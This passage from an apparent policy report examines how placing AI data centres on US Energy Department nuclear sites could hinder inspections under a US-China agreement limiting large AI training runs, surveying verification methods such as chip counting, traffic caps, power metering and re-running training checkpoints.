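A data centre's surroundings could also change. An Oak Ridge tenant might have to agree to reasonable changes to its project to accommodate new government facilities or programmes nearby. At Savannah River, where leases could last up to 50 years, the NNSA could start weapons work on a neighbouring plot long after the data centre opened. The road to the data centre might become more sensitive even if the tenant's land stayed outside every security area.

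### The "critical defense facility" label

President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 that could formally link some of these data centres to defence. The order, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), is mostly about building reactors at military bases and Energy Department sites. But section 4(a) directs the energy secretary to "initiate the process for designating" AI data centres as critical defense facilities, "where appropriate".

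The secretary therefore has to start a process but does not have to designate any particular data centre. The provision covers data centres "located at or operated in coordination with" the department's facilities, so it could apply to buildings on private land, including the private part of the Piketon campus. The secretary can also designate a data centre "in whole or in part", so one hall used for government work could be designated without the rest of the building.

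It is unclear whether the secretary has designated any. The U.S. Department of Energy cited the executive order among the policies it was carrying out when it named its four sites in July 2025, but choosing land for development is a separate decision from designating a building on it.

The label comes from a section of the Federal Power Act on protecting the grid, and its direct effects concern electricity. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order measures to protect or restore the power supply to designated facilities. The executive order also says that the power plants and other electrical equipment needed to run the data centres "shall be considered defense critical electric infrastructure".

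It is not entirely clear when that second label applies. The text refers to infrastructure "needed to operate such", with no noun after "such", so it could mean every AI data centre at a department site or only those that the secretary has designated. ExchangeMonitor's *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025) took the broader reading, reporting that the label would cover infrastructure supporting data centres on the department's installations. On that reading, the gas plants beside the new campuses could have a defence label even if the data centres did not.

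Section 4(a) does not classify any information, create a security area or restrict foreign visitors. A data centre could keep the same gate and admit the same visitors after it is designated. The order also requires officials to carry it out in a way that "conforms with nonproliferation obligations", although no such obligation yet covers AI.

The indirect effect could be larger. If officials applied the Pentagon's test of proximity to or association with a defence site to an AI agreement, they could cite the designation as evidence that a data centre was a defence site. The data centre's lawyers could reasonably argue that the designation was about maintaining a reliable electricity supply, but under the American wording the officials would decide whether to accept that argument.

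### Three ways to put AI compute on a nuclear site

The simplest arrangement is a commercial data centre on leased land outside the security areas. The company serves ordinary customers, its staff need no clearances, and the government is mainly a landlord. An inspector would have to protect trade secrets and might need a site badge, but would not see Restricted Data inside the building.

The announced projects look most like this. OpenAI is to be the tenant at Portsmouth and, according to Sweetspot, the NNSA wanted the Savannah River land primarily for commercial AI work. The Department of Energy asked for data centres at Oak Ridge that could "meet commercial market needs". Savannah River is the least clear case because of the entry rules for the wider site. The NNSA also requires security evaluations before any lease, and these could add conditions that were not in the original tender.

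In a mixed data centre, one company would run both commercial work and classified government work. The sensible design would put the classified work in a separate hall with its own limited area, entrance and network, leaving the commercial halls under ordinary rules. Inspectors could then visit most of the building without entering the classified part. If the operator moved classified jobs around the building to use spare chips, the limited area might have to cover the whole building.

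The department has shown some interest in sharing these buildings. For the parcel beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it wanted proposals that could support the laboratory's computing needs from as early as October 2028, and it listed national security among the missions a project might serve. According to Sweetspot, bidders could explore agreements to sell data services to the department, but their projects had to be viable without such agreements. The laboratory does a great deal of unclassified science, so an agreement would not necessarily involve secrets. At Paducah, the offer's stated aims included support for "national defense initiatives", a phrase too vague to show whether anyone intended classified computing there.

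The last possibility is a government computer inside a security area, used by cleared staff for weapons or intelligence work. A separate NNSA request for information fits this possibility better than any of the leases. The agency asked companies and universities how advanced AI could help with nuclear weapons development and nonproliferation, including how to develop AI on classified data, with replies due in January 2026. It could buy computing capacity from a contractor for that work or use its own machines. If those machines were inside a security area, they would be the strongest candidates for a national security exclusion, and even a fairly open AI agreement might leave them out.

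None of the leased projects appears to be a government computer of this sort. It is harder to judge whether they will stay purely commercial, because the government's computing contracts and the final lease terms may never be fully public. A tenant could add a classified hall years after opening without changing the building's exterior, and neither the tenant nor the department would necessarily have a reason to announce it.

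## What would an AI agreement need declared and inspected?

If the United States and China agreed that no very large AI training run should happen in secret, they would first have to define "very large". The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and reaching a high one requires many chips. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify the general-purpose models subject to its strictest rules. An agreement could use the same threshold and require each state to declare every training run above it.

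Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips run below their maximum speed in training because they spend much of their time waiting for data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives 40% of the maximum as an example. At 40%, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. Those chips would draw about 12 megawatts.

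The first phase of the Piketon campus, at 4.25 gigawatts, could power about 3.5 million H100s. Inspectors there would be looking for runs at the threshold, each of which would use less than 0.3% of the computing those chips could do in a month. The real share would be smaller, because Nvidia's newer chips do more with the same power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require official approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would have broken the ban. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many university departments.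 The limits are deliberately low. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. A rule that only required large runs to be declared would affect far fewer buildings.

### What goes into the declaration

The declaration would first list the number of chips, their models and serial numbers, the building's address, its owner and operator, and how much power it can draw. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which owners record their chips and any sale or move. They think governments could set one up in less than a year, given the will. Inspectors would also want to know which chips are connected to each other and how fast the connections are, because a large training run needs fast links among thousands of chips.

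An agreement would also need a log of how the chips are used. For most jobs, the log might give only the number of chips, the start and end times and the type of work. For a training run, the operator would also keep a transcript with everything needed to repeat the run, including the data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model saved at intervals. No company would hand over this transcript willingly, so the operator could keep it and give inspectors a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. If the operator later altered the transcript, it would no longer match the hash.

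With these records, inspectors can do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and a training run at the threshold needs about 6.9 million. If inspectors can confirm that 1 million chip-hours went on answering customers' questions, they can rule out a secret run of that size that month without knowing how the remaining 6.2 million were used.

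The same method is much harder to apply at Piketon's scale. Its 3.5 million chips would provide about 2.5 billion chip-hours a month, and inspectors who had verified 99% of those hours would still have 25 million unexplained, enough for three secret runs. An operator could also spread a run over several months or buildings. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 in each of 20 data centres. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%, a government set on cheating would probably pay. The accounts would therefore have to cover all of a country's declared data centres together.

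An operator's accounts of its computing can also fail to balance for innocent reasons. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that nominally needs 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could exaggerate the amount of repeated work to hide other computing. Uranium plants have a similar problem with material unaccounted for, but for AI training nobody has decades of measurements to show how large a discrepancy is normal.

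### Checking the building

A declaration is an unverified claim, and the United Nations warns in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors.

Inspectors would start by counting the chips, and a sample would usually be enough. If 100 of 10,000 declared chips were missing, a check of 300 positions chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Identifying the chips is harder, because a cheat could copy ordinary serial numbers onto other hardware. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to identify each chip by a secret key stored inside it, but they doubt that current chips could protect the key from a capable government with physical access.

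*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Miles Brundage and colleagues' four-level scheme for auditing AI companies. The top level, which they do not yet consider feasible, adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and constant monitoring for deception. Inspectors could therefore carry out a routine count now, but may not yet be able to detect cheating by a determined government.

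Seals and cameras would cover the time between visits. Data centres already have many cameras, but inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the racks to see whether anyone added, removed or altered chips. They could also watch the doors and loading bays, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile factories. Video could replace some visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells someone on site where to take the camera. It rates these walkthroughs as less invasive than a visit, and fixed video as intrusive mainly during setup.

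The inspectors would then compare the building with its declared design, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. A hall that holds 5,000 H100s should need about 6 megawatts. If its transformers and cooling plant could handle 12 megawatts, the inspectors would ask why. The operator might have left room to expand, as is common, but inspectors could seal the spare capacity or come back to check it.

By this point inspectors would know a good deal about the chips but almost nothing about what the chips were computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools.

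### Telling training from ordinary use

Training a model and running a finished one use the same basic arithmetic. Inspectors could tell them apart by reading the code, which needs no new technology but exposes what the operator most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. They therefore looked for signs that inspectors could observe from outside the chips, and analysed network traffic in the most detail.

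In a large training run, groups of chips process different batches of data and must repeatedly exchange adjustments to the model. These adjustments, called gradients, are about as large as the model itself. A group used only to answer questions receives and sends text, which is tiny by comparison.

The worked example uses Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 and which has 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Meta trained it mostly on groups of 128 H100s, which Scher and Thiergart call pods. Each parameter has a 16-bit gradient, so a full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. Each pod has to send and receive a full set every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. The same pod could read about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which at 17 bits a token is 85 kilobytes a second. Writing text is slower and needs only about 17 kilobytes a second.

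A cheat would use training methods that send less data between pods than ordinary training does. Researchers have trained small models whose pods exchange updates a hundred times less often, and others have compressed the updates about a hundredfold. If both methods worked together on a model like Llama, the traffic would fall to 13.1 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a cap of 1 megabit a second, which is enough for text but would make even this low-traffic training about a hundred times slower.

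| What a 128-chip pod is doing | Data per second, each way unless stated |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training redesigned to save traffic | 13.1 megabytes |
| Proposed cap (1 megabit) | 125 kilobytes |
| Reading text | 85 kilobytes, inward |
| Writing text | 17 kilobytes, outward |

With the cap, a run that would otherwise take a month would take about eight years. Scher and Thiergart also tried another way to cheat, in which each pod holds a few layers of a much larger model and passes its results to the next. They found this would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama, even after allowing for a hundredfold improvement.

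The cap would slow normal operation. A pod would need 75 days to load the Llama model through it, so the equipment would need a switch that allowed full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours, with a camera on the switch. The cap might also be too low for images and video. Each pod might need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, since a hidden transmitter no faster than a 5G phone could carry enough data to defeat the cap. But inspectors would only have to check cables and switches, not code, and the authors think existing equipment could be adapted with small changes within two years.

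The paper's figures are illustrative and based on a 2024 model. The paper also notes that the cap would be weaker if most of the computation in training went into generating text for the model to learn from, because the pods could do that part at full speed. Developers have since moved some way in this direction, making heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A cap based on Llama might therefore limit the training methods of 2024 more effectively than today's.

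The cap would also help inspectors check only some of the chips. An operator could accept it on pods that serve customers, and inspectors could then rule out those pods' use in any large training run. The cluster that does the declared training would have to stay uncapped, so inspectors would need another way to check it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic, instead of limiting it, where the data centre connects to the outside world. Inspectors could compare the resulting evidence with the declared work, but the method cannot find undeclared chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes combining network taps, which copy traffic, with controls on what information can leave, so that neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

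Inspectors could also use electricity meters. The operator would show them the code for one approved job while they recorded its pattern of power use. They would then watch only the meter, and ask to see code again if the pattern changed. Researchers have identified types of computing this way, but with no operator trying to fool them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training might keep a chip at 40% of its maximum and ordinary use at 20%, so an operator could disguise a training run as ordinary use by slowing it to half speed. A one-month run would then take two months, a delay a government might well accept.

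### Re-running a sample

The most thorough check on a declared training run is to repeat part of it. Inspectors pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random from the transcript, load the earlier one with the same data and settings, and continue the training. If they arrive at the later checkpoint, the operator probably did that part of the run as declared. Inspectors need to repeat only a few short stretches, so they need far fewer chips than the original run. An operator who had gone over the threshold and declared a shorter run would still have to explain the chip-hours that the declared run didn't account for.

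This check would take place in a mutually trusted data centre, a facility that all parties accept as secure. The transcript would go in, and only an answer such as "match" or "no match" would come out. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains the principle: one party can run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. The facility could also check other claims, such as a model's score on a safety test.

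Nobody has built a facility for re-running AI computations to verify them, and getting both countries to trust one may be harder than building it. Chinese officials would worry about hidden backdoors in American-designed chips, and American officials would worry about the same in Chinese ones. Processors with fully public designs exist, but they are far too slow for this work. Scher and Thiergart suggest a site in a neutral country and estimate that re-running is one to five years away. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also list the unsolved technical problem of detecting data and code designed to pass a re-run while hiding what really happened. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include re-running.

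### What outsiders can learn without entry

National technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, would let countries check some of each other's compliance without anyone's permission. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means and not to deliberately hide things from them. An AI agreement could include the same two promises. The second might rule out, for example, disguising a data centre's cooling plant.

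Data centres are recognisable from above mainly by their cooling. Heat images can also show that one is in use, because the chips run day and night and keep the building at a steady temperature. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. A run at the example threshold would need a data centre of about that size to finish in a month. To finish in six months, it would need only about 1,600 chips, which could fit in an inconspicuous building. Even when satellites find a data centre, they are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips or ordinary servers.

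Electricity records have similar limits. Five thousand H100s use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which is easy to miss in a town's electricity supply. A government could also keep the load off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors, which produce tens to hundreds of megawatts each, as one way to do this.

Sales records are more useful, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A separate Epoch survey of large data centres located only about 15% of the chips. Outsiders can often find out who bought a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as agreements try to cover smaller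 amounts of computing.

None of these methods shows what the chips are computing. Apart from spies and hackers, only people who work at the site can tell outsiders that, so many proposals include whistleblower protection and staff interviews. Both are cheap and need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government that staffed a secret project with a few trusted people might never have a leak.

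### How ready are the methods?

Baker and colleagues organise the whole task into six layers, each of which should be able to expose a violation on its own:

- security features inside the chips, which log what they do
- network taps that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, with re-running to check the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
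- national intelligence

They judge that states "could eventually" verify an agreement this way, but they think a state could probably get round the first three layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The last three layers could start with little preparation but offer less certainty. The study draws on interviews with 18 experts and covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which suits a rule about large training runs.

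The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, is somewhat more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips from the start, so that it need not wait for better technology. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would work if governments adopted it today, but accept that governments will not do so.

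China's view matters as much as America's, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has authors from both countries. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published the paper on 24 November, four days after Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi. It discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more testing. Its joint authorship suggests that Chinese and American specialists can at least discuss the same list of methods. There is also some demand from industry. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the main AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for pacing AI development.

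The optimistic estimates depend heavily on access. Scher and Thiergart say that theirs assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that they have low confidence in most of them. They are hopeful mainly because inspectors who can enter a building and examine the machines often don't need technology that doesn't exist yet. By the same reasoning, an agreement would need that technology much more wherever inspectors could not go, and they advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis. The research is therefore a better guide to what inspectors could verify once inside than to whether a government would let them in.

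Before admitting inspectors, a security official would want to know what else they might learn. Counting chips could reveal little beyond the size of the hall, but if inspectors re-ran a declared computation to check it, a leak could expose the model itself.

| Check | Access it needs | What an inspector might see by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | Entry to the halls, close enough to read or scan the hardware | Customers' names on racks, unannounced equipment, anything visible on the way in |
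| Seals and cameras | Entry to install and service them, then a video feed | Staff faces, working routines, screens, security patrols |
| Comparing the building with its design | Floor plans and a tour that includes power and cooling plant | Alarm systems, weak points in the power supply, rooms for other work |
| Capping traffic between pods | Entry to inspect cables and switches, with cameras on them | How the operator arranges its chips |
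| Recording network traffic | A device on the data centre's outside link or between chips | When users are busy, and the content of messages if the device can read them |
| Metering power | Meters on the supply or the racks, and a brief look at code | The timing of sensitive jobs, parts of the code |
| Re-running samples | The transcript, inside a mutually trusted data centre | The model, its training data and its code, if the facility leaks |
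| Interviewing staff | Private conversations with employees | Whatever the employee knows about other projects |
| Satellite and heat images | None | Activity at neighbouring buildings, which satellites can already observe |
| Chip sales records | Cooperation from manufacturers and sellers | Purchases by military or intelligence agencies |

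## How could siting on restricted land obstruct verification, and how much would it matter?

Scher and Thiergart list keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities as one measure that would make AI agreements easier to verify. If a data centre is part of a military installation, foreign inspectors who come to count chips might learn secrets unrelated to AI. A host who expects this will restrict or refuse their visits. Inspections, and chip tracking in general, could then become "much more difficult".

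The warning is one sentence in a long appendix, without an example. It also concerns military installations. Energy Department sites are not military installations in the usual sense, although Savannah River comes close because the NNSA works there. The full case against co-location therefore has to draw on other research, mostly on arms control.

The strongest argument that siting on restricted land would obstruct verification is that inspectors must see a good deal to reassure a rival, and a nuclear site is where the host has the most reason to limit what they see. AI compute makes this conflict worse because the same chips can serve a consumer chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. A single campus is also large enough that an agreement excluding it might not be worth having. And if the United States closed its campuses on nuclear land to inspectors, China could give the same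 reason for closing data centres on its own military land.

### Why reassuring a rival can be dangerous

Arms races are expensive, yet rivals seldom agree to limit them, partly because each fears the other will cheat. A government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments often dare not do this, because an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

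The model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in any month, that each month's work lowers the first state's payoff by 1 unit, and that success would leave that state 60 units better off than being caught and punished. A month of cheating then brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5 units.

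But the cheat could also lose the benefits of the deal, worth say 10 units. It loses them if the programme succeeds and becomes known, or if inspectors find it first. If inspectors have a chance *p* of finding an unfinished programme in a given month, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*). This loss must be at least 5 units to make cheating unprofitable, so *p* must be at least 44%.

The watching state needs enough openness to give it at least that 44% chance of detection. The inspected state also has a limit on how much openness it can safely allow, because beyond some point the watching state would know so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack, or to build up its own forces. If that limit corresponds to a 70% chance of detection, the two states can settle anywhere between 44% and 70%. If it corresponds to 30%, no deal will work, however much both sides want one.

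Siting affects how much inspection a host can safely allow. Inspectors need to see as much beside a plutonium vault as in an industrial park, because the chips and the temptation to misuse them are the same. But beside the vault, every extra camera or visit poses a greater security risk to the host. According to Coe and Vaynman, the severity of this trade-off depends partly on which other secrets are "colocated" with whatever the agreement limits. They contrast a country where civilian firms with no security role own the relevant sites with one where the military owns and runs them. A leased campus falls between the two, since a private company runs it on a government nuclear site.

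Arms control between the world wars offers some evidence that limits are harder to agree when they require on-site inspection. The naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could count them. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, which inspectors would have had to check on site. Britain had no secret build-up to hide, but it opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and it did not want other countries to find out.

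A data centre is hard to hide, as a battleship was, but nobody outside can tell whether it serves civilian or military customers, which was also true of aircraft factories in the 1920s.

Coe and Vaynman also studied the Cold War and Iraq after 1991. The arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other things besides the trade-off also prevented agreements, so not all of that spending can be attributed to it. They picked the settings for variety, so the cases show that the problem recurs but not how often it decides the outcome.

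### Computers that mix with everything

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assessed how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one. If a technology's uses are hard to distinguish and it is widely used, inspectors have to look closely, and they then see much that they did not come to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They found five technologies there, including drones and cyber weapons, and only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

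Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it is isolated. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants have few uses and usually stand apart from everything else, so an inspector at one learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states could accept IAEA inspections.

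If governments could open nuclear sites to inspectors because nuclear technology was separate from everything else, and AI is not, then putting AI data centres on those sites is an odd choice. An AI inspector would come close to nuclear secrets, and an IAEA inspector might come close to commercial or even military computing.

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", but this is a weaker objection to the agreements discussed here than it sounds, because it concerns limits on military uses of AI. Inspectors enforcing those limits would have to tell military systems from civilian ones. A rule on the size of training runs would apply to both, so inspectors could measure a run without knowing its purpose. The study also excluded components such as microprocessors, so it did not test its theory on chips. Even under a size rule, measuring a run on shared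 machines may reveal something about the military work they also do.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies both theories to AI compute. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. A monitor checking the size of a run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings support national security work.

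Daley also argues that these problems make one another worse. Suppose the Energy Department worries about spying at Savannah River and bans cameras that face the road. Chinese officials would then be less sure what is entering the data centre. Opponents of the agreement in Beijing would use that doubt to demand more access, which would worry the Energy Department more. Better software might not help, because the programs that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from records that looked harmless when the host released them.

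This argument is based on the history of nuclear talks, and nobody has tested it on AI. It also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. Daley accepts that a country expecting a permanent advantage from being first would not join an agreement, in which case the location of its data centres would not matter.

### How the obstruction would come about

At a particular site, there are four likely routes to a refusal:

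- officials exclude the data centre because of where it is
- inspectors might see neighbouring secrets by accident
- classified and commercial work share chips or a power supply
- a rival claims the same exclusion for its own military sites

The risk depends on whether the facility is a commercial data centre on leased land, a mixed one that also does classified work, or a government computer inside a security area. The ratings below are rough judgements.

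| Route | Commercial, on leased land | Mixed | Government computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by location | Possible if the wording covers associated locations | Likely for the classified hall, possible for the rest | Almost certain |
| Accidental exposure | Low on most plots, higher if the access road passes sensitive work | Moderate, since secrets are in the same building | High |
| Shared chips or power | Low if the power supply is separate | High, unless the classified hall has its own chips | Inspectors could check almost no jobs without seeing secrets |
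| Reciprocity | A rival could close ordinary data centres on its own bases | A rival could call part of any data centre classified | Both sides would probably want to exempt such machines |

If negotiators copied the American wording, officials could leave a data centre out of the US declaration even if it held no secrets. The campus would fit badly into any scheme for finding violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides that work into two tasks: ensuring that few advanced chips are in use at undeclared locations, and checking the chips at declared ones. An excluded campus would be undeclared even though its location was widely known. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so the campus would violate it simply by housing a larger group than that.

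Even if inspectors had a clear right of entry, accidental exposure of weapons work could cause trouble. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspectors who catalogue chip identifiers, analyse activity logs and examine the records of large training runs. In the most intensive version, they are on site at all times. None of these tasks involves looking at weapons work, but someone who drove through Savannah River every day for two years would notice convoys, shift changes and which buildings were busy at night. A fixed camera at a loading bay might also record whatever passed behind the lorries.

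An escorted visit by minibus would reveal much less. At the East Tennessee Technology Park, which already has a viewing platform for tourists, an inspector on the way to a data centre would see hardly anything that the public cannot already see.

Scher and Thiergart separately recommend keeping other kinds of computing out of AI data centres. Inspectors can compare the electricity a building uses with the amount its declared chips should need, but the comparison fails if other machines draw heavily on the same supply.

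Suppose one power plant serves an AI campus and 50 megawatts of classified equipment next door. If inspectors are not allowed to ask how much power the classified equipment uses, they cannot rule out that the 50 megawatts feeds about 33,000 undeclared chips. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in nine days. A separate metered supply would let inspectors account for the campus's power, but they would still know nothing about the building next door. Developers are planning new power plants for the campuses in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina, which should make separate metering easier if those plants do not also supply the rest of the site.

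Verification is harder when commercial and classified jobs share chips. A 1-gigawatt campus might have 670,000 chips, which provide about 480 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator reserved a tenth of that time for classified jobs and logged them without details, inspectors would have 48 million unexplained chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so inspectors could account for every commercial job and still be unable to rule out six secret runs. They probably could not re-run a sample of the classified jobs either, because the data might include Restricted Data and a foreign government would share control of the facility used for the re-runs.

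A commercial tenant with no classified customers would avoid this problem. A separate classified hall would avoid most of it if the hall had its own chips and power. Inspectors would know how large the closed part was even if they never went in.

### What a rival could claim in return

If the United States obtained an exclusion for its nuclear sites, China could claim the same. The trade-off remains when inspection is mutual. In an online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other, and the main results still hold.

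Identical wording might even favour China. American developers announce the power capacity of their data centres in press releases, and Ohio residents can question a data centre's terms at a public meeting. The Chinese government could put a data centre on a military base without announcing it. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War saw their country's openness as a disadvantage against the Soviet Union. The United States therefore tended to want inspections, and the Soviets tended to resist them. An American negotiator who insisted on a broad exclusion for AI would give up access to Chinese sites that the United States has fewer other ways to learn about.

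In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States asked for the right to inspect missile-related facilities anywhere and at any time, but eventually concluded that it could not accept such visits at its own plants. Something similar could happen with AI if US officials demanded entry to Chinese military data centres before anyone had worked out what the same rule would mean at Savannah River.

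An exclusion might also influence where governments build, because a government that wants to hide a training run would have good reason to put the data centre near weapons work if that exempted it from inspection. Over ten years or so, the exempt sites could attract the work that the agreement was meant to limit. The United States appears to have chosen its nuclear sites for their land and, in some cases, their power connections, but a Chinese official could still suspect that it chose them to avoid inspection.

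### How much could one closed campus compute?

Amentum's proposed data centre at Savannah River is a convenient example because it would use 1 gigawatt. Scher and Thiergart put the power needs of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Adding about 15% for cooling and other overheads brings this to 1.5 kilowatts, so 1 gigawatt could run about 670,000 chips. If each does 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in training, the daily total is:

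670,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations

At this rate, the campus would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about ten hours. In a little over four days it would reach 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets lower limits. The campus would pass the level that requires monitoring, 10²², in under 40 seconds, and the ban at 10²⁴ in about an hour. It could repeat the computation used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, in about five hours.

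The assumptions are uncertain, especially the choice of chip. The H100 is already old, and these campuses will use its successors. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, which would be 6.6-fold over four years. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
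|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 hours | 4.3 days |
| No allowance for cooling | 9 hours | 3.8 days |
| 50% utilisation | 8 hours | 3.5 days |
| 20% utilisation | 21 hours | 8.7 days |
| Only a tenth of the chips | 4.3 days | 43 days |
| Chips 6.6 times as efficient | 1.6 hours | 16 hours |

None of these changes would bring a closed campus below the compute thresholds that governments and researchers have proposed. A single hall with a tenth of the chips could pass 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. Paducah would have nearly twice as much power as Savannah River, and the first phase at Piketon would have more than four times as much.

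A real training run would take longer than these times, though, because spreading it over 670,000 chips would require enormous traffic between them, and the chips would spend more time waiting. A developer might instead use 100,000 chips, in which case a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days. Since the campus could do six such runs at once, its total monthly computation, about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in the starting case, is a better guide to its capacity than how fast it could finish one run.

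An operator with paying customers could not divert the whole campus either, because a popular chatbot would be down for four days and users would complain within minutes. Taking a tenth of the chips for six weeks would be easier to explain as maintenance or research, so the 43-day figure is probably closer to what a cheat would try.

These speeds affect the kind of access that inspectors need. As Daley points out, a system that finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. If a site took two days to issue a badge and approve a laptop, a run of 10²⁵ operations could begin and end before the inspector got in. Continuous monitoring with cameras and meters would solve this, but these are also the instruments that a security officer on a nuclear site would most want to restrict.

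### Could a government simply waive its own secrecy?

A president who wanted an AI agreement could decide not to use the national security exclusion. Adversaries sometimes accept intrusive checks, and Vaynman argues in a 2026 book on arms control that they can do so when domestic politics is uncertain, for instance after a change of leader. States that had expected the other side to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

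This is a good answer to the concern that a site's location would keep inspectors out, particularly for a commercial campus with no secrets of its own, but a weaker answer to the concern that inspectors would accidentally see secret work nearby. The NNSA's work at Savannah River would stay secret even if the president strongly wanted a treaty, so officials would still have to plan the inspectors' route to avoid exposing it.

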